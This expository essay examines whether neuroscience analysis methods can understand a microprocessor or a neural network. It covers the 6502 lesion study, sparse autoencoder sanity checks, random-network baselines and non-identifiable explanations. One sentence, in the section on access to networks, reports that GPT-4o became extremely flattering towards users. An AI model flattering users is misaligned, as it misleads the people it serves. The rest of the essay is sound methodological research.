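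The analysis correctly indicated that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. In Donkey Kong it also indicated communication between the two parts of the decoder, which actually work independently. In Pitfall it showed no influence of the accumulator on the registers, although the accumulator does affect them. Pitfall may not have used that connection much during the recording, in which case the result was accurate for that period but not for the chip in general. A neuroscientist studying a brain would have had no way to tell the correct links from the mistaken one.

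Finally, they searched for a few patterns that would summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates the activity of transistor $i$ at time $t$ as

$$x_{it} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_{ik}\,h_{kt},$$

where $h_{kt}$ is the strength of component $k$ at that time, $w_{ik}$ is how strongly the transistor takes part in it, and none of these numbers can be negative. They chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared each with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock. Another followed the signal that sets whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

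Neuroscientists usually take such a match as evidence that the variable matters to how the brain works. The clock and the read-write signal do matter to how the processor works, so this conclusion would have been correct. But it wouldn't have helped anyone discover instructions, registers or addition. The matches were also selected from 150 possible pairings of a component with a signal, and without a list of the right signals, researchers would have had to guess what to compare the components with.

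### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording posted a first version of the paper in May 2016, and neuroscientists soon objected that a chip is not a brain. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski points out that a small team engineered the 6502 to exact specifications, so chips and brains may require different methods. Jonas and Kording reply that both consist of many small units, organised into specialised modules that route information and hold memories. They also argue that the chip should be easier to understand because it is deterministic, has only one type of transistor and cannot reorganise itself after damage. In a question-and-answer session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), Jonas called the ability to recover from damage the biggest problem for lesion studies in complex animals.

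One system can be simpler than another overall and still be harder to analyze with a particular method. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) explains why this might be true of the chip. A computer runs a layer of software on general-purpose hardware, while the brain seems to build more of its abilities into its physical structure. This would explain why damage to a brain region often removes a specific ability, while damage to a transistor doesn't. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a brain lesion usually destroys a very large number of neurons at once. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they don't count knowing where a function is located as understanding it.

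A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, extends the objection to artificial networks. Engineers design each layer of a computer so that people working on the other layers can ignore it. A game programmer doesn't think about transistors, and there is little reason for a transistor's activity to resemble anything in the game. Learning instead adjusts all the parts of a brain or network together, according to how the whole performs. The post suggests that this ties internal activity more closely to the outside world, and that neuroscience methods therefore find more in brains and language models than they did in the 6502.

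AlexNet's bed unit supports this argument, because removing it made the network worse at recognising places that beds help to identify. No transistor in the 6502 has a comparable relation to Donkey Kong. But the post offers the explanation as a guess, and the comparison is uneven, because interpretability researchers usually choose their inputs much more carefully than Jonas and Kording did. Language models also have something like software, since the prompt sets the task. The attention heads that move names in GPT-2 small do so in ordinary text as well as in the test sentences. A researcher who tested only three prompts could easily mistake a general-purpose head for one that serves a single prompt.

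SelfAwarePatterns also objects to the choice of behaviour. It compares testing a damaged processor on Donkey Kong to testing a brain-damaged patient on Donkey Kong and nothing else, and suggests testing general functions instead, such as adding two numbers or storing one in memory. Jonas and Kording largely agree, writing that the lesions could have produced more meaningful results if the processor had repeated the same arithmetic operation at every step. They used games because neuroscientists face the same difficulty. Even a simple task for an animal involves attention, perception and movement together, and experimenters cannot load a program into a brain that makes it do only one thing.

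Others blamed the experimenters rather than the methods. Jonas said in the PLOS Science Wednesday session that one response to the paper was that it only showed he was a bad experimentalist. Many neuroscientists accepted the criticism of every method except the one they used. The paper says it tests the "naïve use" of these methods, and it lists some limits of the factorisation: the recordings covered only start-up, the method could not capture nonlinear relations, and it did not look for a hierarchy. The study is therefore good evidence that a researcher can apply standard methods, get results that look normal for the field, and still miss how the system works. It is much weaker evidence about what an expert could achieve by using the results to plan further experiments.

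Jonas and Kording never tried stimulation, an especially important omission that Benster notes in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*. Stimulation here means imposing chosen states on a small part of the chip and observing the output. He suggests starting with one transistor, then moving to a few at a time to discover the logic gates, then to circuits such as an adder. With the wiring diagram, this could lead to a description that would satisfy an engineer. He adds that this would be much harder in a brain, because nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has such a hierarchy.

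Several partial findings were correct. HackSpace's *how is your brain like a microprocessor* lists the two-phase clock, the importance of the read-write signal and the links between modules found with Granger causality, but agrees that no analysis revealed the chip's higher-level organisation. SelfAwarePatterns warns against treating understanding as all or nothing, since limited knowledge of a brain can still be useful. This is a fair criticism of readers who concluded from the study that neuroscience is worthless. But it doesn't show how to tell correct findings from mistaken ones, which Jonas and Kording could do only because they already knew how the chip worked.

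### What would have helped

Jonas and Kording name three things that would have brought them closer to understanding the processor. They could have isolated one computation, for example by controlling which code the processor ran during each lesion. They could have used analyses that search for hierarchical structure or combine data from several processors. Most obviously, they say, a better theory would have helped, because researchers who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

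*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) uses the study to show the gap between mapping a structure and explaining its function, and notes that the analyses failed to recover the chip's instruction set even with perfect connectivity data. The instruction set is the list of operations a program can request, and it is hard to find without a theory. Each instruction corresponds to a pattern of bits that the decoder turns into control signals. A researcher who doesn't suspect that the bits arriving from memory are commands has no reason to sort the recordings by instruction, and averaging over all instructions hides the differences between them.

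Some later work tries to supply what was missing. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites both Lazebnik and the microprocessor study as reasons to formally define what it means to reverse engineer a circuit. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* responds to Jonas and Kording's challenge by applying engineering methods to a real nervous system, specifically the circuit that tracks which way a fruit fly is facing. It derived the circuit's effective layout, then searched for connection strengths that would make the circuit behave as a ring attractor, in which a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns. This circuit has fewer than a hundred neurons, and the researcher knew from the start what it computes.

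### Better methods on the same chip

Kording returned to the 6502 in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022). He and Wang first established by experiment which transistors affect which others. They divided a recording into 320 periods, changed the state of one transistor at a time in the middle of each period, and compared every other transistor with its state in an undisturbed run. If another transistor differed within the next half clock cycle, they counted the pair as causal. In one period, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs passed this test.

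They then trained a neural network to identify causal pairs from undisturbed recordings alone. It learned from half of the chip's transistors, recorded while the chip ran Donkey Kong, and they tested it on the other half. They scored each method by average precision, which measures what share of the pairs a method ranks highest are causal. Random guessing would score about 0.01 in a period like the one above.

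| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The trained network did much better than the standard methods, including on two games it had never seen. Average precision matters here because AUROC made the standard methods look good. Correlation had an AUROC of 0.87 on Donkey Kong, but because so few pairs are causal, most of the pairs it ranked highly were not causal.

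The result supports Jonas and Kording's proposal to use the chip as a testing ground, but the network doesn't recover the chip's organisation. It classifies pairs of transistors without grouping them into adders or registers. It also needs many known causal links to learn from. Researchers can get these links directly by experimenting on the simulated chip, but they are hard to obtain in systems where experiments are difficult, which is where the method would be most useful.

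Even a complete list of causal pairs would have to specify when each effect occurs. Wang and Kording found that disturbing one transistor changed many others at one moment, but only a few or hardly any at other moments. Its influence can spread so widely because it acts on another transistor that connects directly to a clock wire. Disturbing a different transistor changed nothing else at the moment they tested it, although it is wired to others. A lesion that lasts for the whole run combines the effects from all these moments.

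### Does full access make networks easier to understand?

Interpretability researchers have the same kind of access to a network that Jonas and Kording had to the chip, and some see this as a reason for optimism. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than biological systems because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He adds that biologists are not discouraged by their task, so AI researchers shouldn't be either.

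That description fits the 6502 even better. Jonas and Kording could measure everything in it, and the standard methods still fell short, so complete access is not enough by itself. Anyone who argues from access has to explain which experiments it makes possible and why those would succeed.

Jonas and Kording used very little of their access to the chip. Their lesion study gave one yes-or-no result for each of 3,510 transistors in each of three games, or 10,530 results in all. They didn't write test programs, impose chosen inputs on a module or copy activity from one run into another, partly because neuroscientists can't do these things with brains. Their study therefore tests what a neuroscientist's usual methods would reveal with perfect recordings, and leaves open what someone could learn by using the access fully.

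Activation patching would be a powerful method on an adder. Suppose the processor computes 3 + 4 (011 + 100 in binary) in one run and 3 + 5 (011 + 101) in another. Only the second run produces a carry from the lowest column, where 1 + 1 makes 10. A researcher who suspects that a certain wire holds this carry can copy the wire's value from the second run into the first. The carry is worth 2, so if the researcher is right, the answer should change from 7 to 9. If the wire instead switched the output to the second run's answer, the result would be 8. Repeated with a few more pairs of numbers, this experiment would establish what the wire does far better than any number of lesions made while the processor runs Donkey Kong.

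Researchers do experiments like this on language models, as they did for the name task in GPT-2 small, so the failure on the chip is a poor guide to what targeted experiments can achieve in networks. It is more relevant to studies in which researchers collect top-activating examples, ablation scores or components from a broad set of inputs and expect an explanation to emerge.

But the carry experiment starts from the idea that the circuit adds binary numbers. There are more than $10^{21}$ ways to choose eight of the chip's 1,904 connections, and only a few of them are the eight bits of a number. The wiring diagram rules out nearly all the others, but a researcher still has to think of looking for a number. Researchers studying the name task in GPT-2 could guess the variables because people understand names and sentences. They may not be able to guess the variables behind a behaviour that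 has no familiar description, and access to the activations doesn't supply them.

Potts's point that people built these systems is also weaker for networks than for the chip. The 6502's designers chose its adders and registers, and could have told Jonas and Kording what to look for. A language model's developers choose its layers and training procedure, but not what a particular unit will do.

Potts doesn't claim that access is sufficient. He allows that current approaches may not deliver the needed insights, and he wants deeper theoretical work, much as Jonas and Kording do. He also concedes that, by August 2025, interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering towards users. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it without analysing its internal mechanism. Anthropic's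 later steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did contribute to a safety evaluation, but they changed how the model behaved without fully explaining why.

Some sceptics whom Potts answers make the more basic claim that faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, until they are no use to anyone. Processors show that this needn't happen. According to *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception*, a modern Intel processor has more than 3 billion transistors, nearly a million times as many as the 6502. Engineers can still work with such a chip because they can describe a module by what it does and ignore the transistors inside it.

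They can do this because the designers kept the modules separate. Networks are not trained to keep their parts separate, and if those parts depend heavily on one another, a short description of any one of them will leave out a lot. But if *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* is right, training also gives many internal parts a recognisable relation to the world, which transistors lack. That would make it easier to find a part that tracks something familiar, such as beds or names, though a complete account of how the parts work together might still be harder to reach than it is for the 6502. The post concludes that researchers can find and sometimes steer such variables in both brains and language models, but do not yet have a full mechanistic explanation of either.

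## Testing methods on networks with a known mechanism or none

The microprocessor study was a positive control, a test of whether a method finds a mechanism that is known to be there. In a randomised control, researchers run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned no mechanism, to check that the method doesn't find one anyway. They need both controls because a method could pass the first by marking every part as important, or the second by marking none.

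### Neuroscience's tools on artificial networks

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed trying neuroscience's methods on trained networks. Neuroscientists check that a new method is mathematically sound, but she argues that they seldom ask whether it regularly helps anyone understand a neural circuit. An artificial network is a good place to find out because experimenters have full access to it, so they can't blame a gap in their explanation on an unrecorded brain region.

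The network only has to meet the method's assumptions. It can work differently from a brain, just as neuroscientists can use one method on two species that solve a task differently. Lindsay thinks networks are better for this purpose than the 6502 because their units, like neurons, add up weighted inputs in parallel. But most networks have no internal noise, so they are a poor test of methods that study noise shared between neurons. Methods based on brain rhythms face a similar problem.

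Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task, although this seems to defeat the purpose of a positive control. Researchers who know the answer may unknowingly steer the analysis towards it, and any mechanism simple enough to design may be unlike those that training produces. She would judge a method by the predictions it leads to.

Lindsay's example is a network that classifies handwritten digits with different kinds of visual noise added. Demixed principal component analysis splits the activity of many units into components, each tied as closely as possible to one variable, such as the digit or the kind of noise. If it separates the two well, the researcher can rebuild the activity without the noise components and predict that the network will classify digits more accurately. Lindsay grades the outcome on four levels: nothing interpretable,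 an intuition too vague to act on, an idea for a specific experiment, or an idea that the experiment confirms. She wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and report every result, since failed analyses usually stay unpublished.

Some methods have already performed poorly when tested on networks. Lindsay cites a 2019 study of a popular method that compares neural systems by measuring, within each one, how similar the activity patterns for different inputs are. The results depended partly on properties of the networks unrelated to their function.

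A confirmed prediction is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer, because a wrong explanation can also lead to correct predictions. A confirmed prediction also doesn't show how much the method missed.

### Planted mechanisms and planted features

Researchers can test a method on networks whose mechanism was chosen in advance. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know what every part does. These weights are much tidier than learned ones. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test networks, has weights closer to ordinary ones because each network is trained until its internal steps match a chosen circuit. Lindsay's objection applies to both because people still chose the mechanisms, and a method that recovers them may still fail on a mechanism that nobody would have designed.

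Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted features instead of a mechanism. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built artificial activation vectors from them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is a planted direction, $b_i$ is 1 when that feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random strength. About 20 features were active at a time. Activations should look like this if the superposition hypothesis is right, so sparse autoencoders ought to do well. The researchers also gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

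When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder found almost none of them. One found 3 of the 3,200, counting a learned direction as a match if its cosine similarity to a planted one was above 0.8. Yet these three accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would usually consider fairly good. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, found 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK found 43% and the other three found between 7% and 9%, while all four accounted for about 71% of the variation.

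An autoencoder can rebuild the vectors with the wrong features because 3,200 directions are far more than 100 dimensions require, so many other sets of directions can add up to nearly the same vectors. Ignoring rare features also reduced accuracy very little, because the most common feature could be active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. The autoencoders found almost only the common ones.

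The planted features occurred independently of one another. Real features are correlated, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder. The larger uncertainty is whether real activations are sums of sparse features at all. If they aren't, even TopK's nearly perfect score would be little evidence of how it performs on a language model.

### The dead salmon

The best-known test of a method on a system with nothing to find comes from brain imaging. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found voxels in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional situations.

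The analysis tested every voxel separately without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$, a voxel containing only noise passes one time in twenty. If a scan has 10,000 such voxels, about 500 will pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each voxel's p-value must be below $0.05/10{,}000 = 0.000005$. The chance of even one false alarm in the whole scan is then at most 5%. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the voxels reported.

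These corrections deal with coincidences, but they don't help when the data contain a real signal from a source other than the one the researcher has in mind. If every emotional photograph had slightly shaken the scanner, the signal in some of the dead salmon's voxels would have changed with the photographs reliably enough to pass any correction.

### Film reviews and random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged each layer's activation vectors over the tokens of each sentence. They then found the directions along which these averages varied most and tested whether position along each direction correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations passed $p < 0.05$. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple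 tests, and they expect none of these correlations to remain significant after correction.

They also trained a probe on the random network, and it predicted whether the reviews were positive or negative better than chance. This can't be dismissed as a coincidence among many tests. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can probably learn which vectors accompany words such as "awful". The vectors contain that information even though the network has learned nothing about film reviews.

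Comparing a probe with guessing therefore sets the bar too low. The paper proposes comparing it with the same probe on randomised networks. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the probe's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on the $b$-th of $B$ randomised ones. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 100 randomised networks matches the trained one, $\hat p = 1/101$, or about 0.01. With only 20 randomised networks, $\hat p$ can still fall below 0.05. The researchers applied this test to three probing tasks, using 100 randomised networks for each.

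| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech | BERT | Layers are better by a wide margin | Only the middle layers are better, by less |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | Better even before the first layer | The final layers are clearly better |

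The probe's success in the film-review experiment is not evidence that training produced the sentiment information. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its later layers outperformed the randomised networks by a growing margin, and the difference might have become significant with more than the 1,000 sentences used for this test. For parts of speech, the researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack the information, because much of it comes from the identity of the word and survives a pass through random layers.

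For place names, the randomised networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. If the baseline had been guessing, nearly all of the probe's success would have seemed to come from the layers.

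The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample or the random starting point, or on an uncorrected set of tests. The correlations in the random BERT are an example.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
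- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for instance, a researcher measures whether a linear probe can decode sentiment and reports that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and randomised networks expose many mismatches.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Interpretability researchers had found similar results in image networks well before the random BERT result. A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that such maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are replaced with random ones.

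Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to sparse autoencoders, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained autoencoders on the original and on three randomised versions: the model before training, a version with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, and a version that kept only the trained embeddings and output weights. For comparison, they also gave each token in the trained model a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

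A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder. To score each label, a language model was given passages with certain tokens marked and asked which markings fitted the label. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the scores for the version with inconsistent words were close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smaller models.

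The features in the random and trained networks differed more than their scores did. In the random networks, a feature tended to respond to one token or a few. One feature's top examples mentioned Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and the labelling model described it as nouns for people or things with authority. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. Some of these broad features also had accurate labels, while hardly any features in the random networks were both broad and accurately labelled. Heap and colleagues argue that an average label score doesn't show whether autoencoders have found something a model learned. Given the differences between the features, they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing learned in trained models.

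Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they fixed the directions at random values and trained only the part that determines when each feature is active. In another, training could change the directions, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On a model with 2 billion parameters, these baselines came close to ordinary autoencoders in the accuracy of their labels (0.87 against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders) and in how well their features worked as probes (0.69 against 0.72). They did about as well at editing single facts without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

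The second version is a less demanding test than it sounds, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. That leaves a lot of room for learning. With fully fixed directions, the autoencoders did worse at editing (0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74) and at reconstructing activations (0.58 against 0.85), but they did just as well as probes in at least one setting. The probing score is therefore the least informative of these measures, since an autoencoder with 73,728 features will probably contain some that track a given concept by chance.

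### What a random network inherits

A positive result on a random network may be perfectly true. Suppose that an input vector is a sum of sparse features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer with random weights $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

A random linear layer changes the directions of features but leaves the same features active. Language is sparse, in that any particular word or topic is absent from most sentences. Heap and colleagues use this argument to explain how random layers might preserve features already in the text. Real layers are nonlinear, so they also tested a small random network with a nonlinear step. Its output was fairly sparse even when its input was pure noise, which suggests that the architecture itself can add apparent structure.

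So the autoencoder that found a "Stark" feature in a random transformer was describing something real. It would be a mistake to attribute the feature to training or present it as a step in a learned computation. A random network can test a method only against a particular claim, and the claim determines what to randomise. If researchers want to know what the layers add to the embeddings, they should keep the embeddings and randomise the layers. If they claim that individual units are meaningful, they can apply a random rotation to a layer's activations, which preserves everything a linear probe could read but mixes the units together. Partly trained networks can show when in training a result first appears.

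Heap and colleagues cite a study of models trained on chess games, in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily rare in the way that words are, so a random network doesn't automatically represent them.

Decoding a variable more accurately from a trained network than from random ones isn't evidence that the trained network uses it either. Training may make the variable easier to decode from a part that doesn't affect the rest of the network, like the disconnected copy $h_2$ in the two-unit network.

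### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal methods intervene on the network. In one of them, causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and matches each of its intermediate variables to part of the network's activity. For the sentence about Mary and John, one variable might be the position of the repeated name. The researcher patches the matching activity from one input into the network's run on another, then checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output when the variable is changed in the same way. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the outputs match.

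A variable may be spread over many units, so researchers first transform the layer's activations with a reversible function called the alignment map. They then swap some of the resulting numbers and transform everything back. The map is nearly always linear, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm.

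One of the assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable, and produce new activations that lead to the required output. The map does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, much as a powerful probe can.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. Using nonlinear maps, they matched language models with random weights to the algorithm for the Mary-and-John task with 100% accuracy, and small random networks to the algorithm for a simpler task with over 80%. They could also match the smallest trained Pythia models to the Mary-and-John algorithm, although these models can't do the task. Simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so the complexity of the map may contain information about learning that the accuracy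 doesn't.

The problem doesn't arise with linear maps. But there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Linear maps aren't a complete safeguard either, since the misleading patch in the three-unit network used a single direction.

### Several explanations that all fit

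Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Researchers often look first for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, and they could interpret the units of a single circuit as different sets of logic gates. They also did the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that matched it under patching. They tried only two algorithms, and each matched perfectly in several places.

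XOR can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps, which are what a mechanistic explanation is supposed to describe. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A harder task would rule out more explanations, but a larger network would also allow many more candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites a 2023 paper by Lindsay and Bau to support the point that researchers can produce many incompatible explanations of the same phenomenon.

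That paper traces the problem to two sources. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, as when many different probes fit the same data equally well. Restricting the explanations helps, for example by limiting a probe's complexity. The result of Sutter and colleagues resembles this case, because restricting the map removes it. The second is overdetermination, the redundancy that also makes ablation misleading. This redundancy is in the network itself, so restricting the explanations may not help.

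In the earlier network $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$, both units copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1. A researcher can test a candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and checking whether the output stays the same. The circuit with only $h_1$ passes, and so do the one with only $h_2$ and the one with both. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates. Because the units are interchangeable, neither a general rule about simplicity nor testing on more inputs can choose between them.

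Raising one unit at a time does distinguish the circuits. With an input of 0, setting $h_1$ to 1 changes the output to 1, which rules out the circuit with only $h_2$. Setting $h_2$ to 1 also changes the output to 1, which rules out the circuit with only $h_1$, so only the circuit with both units is left.

This works because the researcher already knew which units to set. In a large network, a second pathway may matter only for certain inputs, and nobody knows beforehand which intervention would reveal it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who can't tell the surviving explanations apart report all of them. Before the extra intervention in the example, the correct report would have been that either unit is sufficient.

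## How far interpretability research rediscovered these warnings

Nearly every warning from neuroscience now has a counterpart in research on artificial networks. This doesn't show that one field learned from the other, because a warning can reach interpretability research in four ways:

- Borrowing: a paper on networks cites a neuroscience source for the warning.
- Training: someone who learned the warning while studying brains applies it to networks, with or without a citation.
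- Shared principle: people in both fields derive the warning from something more general, such as the rule that correlation is not causation.
- Rediscovery: researchers make the faulty inference, or expect a result that doesn't appear, and then work out what went wrong.

Interpretability researchers can learn the same warning in several of these ways. Rediscovery is the worst way, because other people may build on the faulty inference until someone notices the error.

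### The citation record

The warning about decoder weights is the clearest case of interpretability research borrowing from neuroscience. Kindermans and colleagues took both the two-channel example and the correction formula from Haufe and colleagues, and Sven Dähne co-wrote both papers. The warning about selective neurons came largely through researchers' earlier training. Ari Morcos studied neuroscience before he moved to machine learning, and he and his colleagues measured selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience.

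The main papers on probes have a different background. Hewitt and Liang's reference list contains work on language processing and machine learning but no neuroscience. They describe a 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman as the closest to their own. That study found that a probe could read parts of speech from a partly untrained network almost as well as from a trained one. Hewitt and Liang found the same, with 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Their use of meaningless labels also had a precedent in machine learning, where researchers showed in 2017 that networks can memorise random labels.

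The argument about unrestricted decoders came from a principle that applies to both brains and language models. As Ivanova and colleagues point out, Kamitani and Tong raised the problem for brain scans in 2005, and Pimentel and colleagues raised it for language models in 2020. Pimentel and colleagues relied on the data processing inequality, which holds for any chain of processing stages, so their argument didn't require knowledge of the retina.

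Compensation after an ablation looks more like rediscovery, because McGrath and colleagues found the opposite of what they had expected. Something similar happened in work on editing facts, where Hase and colleagues' result contradicted what causal tracing had seemed to imply.

The table pairs eight prominent network papers with earlier neuroscience sources that give the same or a closely related warning.

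| Warning | Neuroscience source | Network paper | Documented background of the network paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful decoder can succeed too easily | Kamitani and Tong, 2005 | Hewitt and Liang, 2019 | Machine learning; no neuroscience in the reference list |
| Decodable information may go unused | Cox and Savoy, 2003 | Ravichander and colleagues, 2020 | Cites network studies for causal alternatives to probing |
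| Decodable information may go unused | Cox and Savoy, 2003 | Elazar and colleagues, 2020 | Earlier work on probes; no neuroscience in the related-work section |
| The selectivity of single units can mislead | Rigotti and colleagues, 2013 | Morcos and colleagues, 2018 | Neuroscience; adapts its selectivity index |
| Decoder weights do not show where a signal lies | Haufe and colleagues, 2013 | Kindermans and colleagues, 2017 | Neuroscience; uses Haufe's formula |
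| The rest of the system responds to a removal | Young and colleagues, 2000 | McGrath and colleagues, 2023 | Follows the discovery of backup heads in GPT-2 small |
| An artificial push can work by an abnormal route | Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017 | Makelov and colleagues, 2023 | Experiments on patching and fact editing |
| A method can find structure where there is none | Bennett and colleagues, 2009 | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 2025 | Neuroscience; takes its title from the salmon scan |

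Three of the eight papers clearly draw on neuroscience, but the eight are not a random sample, so this proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The salmon paper is a mixed case because its title and main comparison come from brain imaging, but people who probe language models had been comparing trained networks with untrained ones since at least 2018.

Researchers who don't cite neuroscience may still know its warnings. Hewitt and Liang cite no neuroscience, but they thank Surya Ganguli, a theorist who works on both brains and artificial networks, for discussions and feedback. Two years later, Hewitt was one of Ivanova's two co-authors on the paper that traces probing back to brain-decoding experiments of the early 2000s.

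A citation doesn't prove that someone used the source well. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, an online post, uses Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study to argue that researchers may lack the concepts to understand what they find. The post describes the study as a thought experiment, but Jonas and Kording carried it out. It also treats lesions and activation patching as the same technique, although they never tried patching.

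### How familiar the warnings were in neuroscience

Reading neuroscience could have helped only if the warnings were easy to find, and the decoding literature was mixed in this respect. The warning that decodable information may not be in a format the brain uses is about as old as probing. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Cox and Savoy for this warning, and Ivanova and colleagues cite the same paper as one of the origins of probing.

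Yet 14 years later, Ritchie and colleagues still called the decoder's dictum "widely held". They anticipated the objection that no working scientist really reasons this way and gave six examples, including studies of brain scans and of recordings from cells. One is Kamitani and Tong's 2005 paper, which suggested that decoding could be extended to the neural basis of many types of mental content. Ivanova and colleagues cite the same paper for its caution about powerful decoders, so someone reading it for guidance might have learned either the caution or the dictum.

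Some neuroscientists did not accept the dictum in practice. Ritchie and colleagues describe several studies in which researchers decoded information from V1 to learn whether attention or expectation affects early vision. The researchers concluded that later areas send signals back to V1, or that V1 takes part in a task, but they did not claim that V1 represents whatever they could decode.

Several groups began probing artificial networks in 2016, a year before Ritchie and his co-authors published their attack on the dictum. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019, and Ravichander and colleagues published their experiments on information that a network's task doesn't require in 2020. Network researchers therefore produced detailed critiques within about four years, while in neuroscience 14 years passed between Cox and Savoy's paper and the article by Ritchie and his co-authors. The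 comparison is somewhat unfair to neuroscientists, because experiments on networks are much quicker and neuroscientists had published shorter warnings in the meantime.

Some of the other warnings were recent too. Haufe and colleagues published their analysis of decoder weights in 2013. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study appeared in its final form in 2017, so researchers who began studying image networks in 2014 could not have read it when they started.

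Gregory was using his radio example to warn about lesions around 1960, and von Monakow had described the distant effects of brain damage long before that. But Otchy and colleagues did not warn about temporary inactivation until 2015, and Lindsay was still calling for tests of neuroscience's methods in 2022. Interpretability researchers who turned to neuroscience would have found good criticism of its methods, but much less evidence about which ones work.

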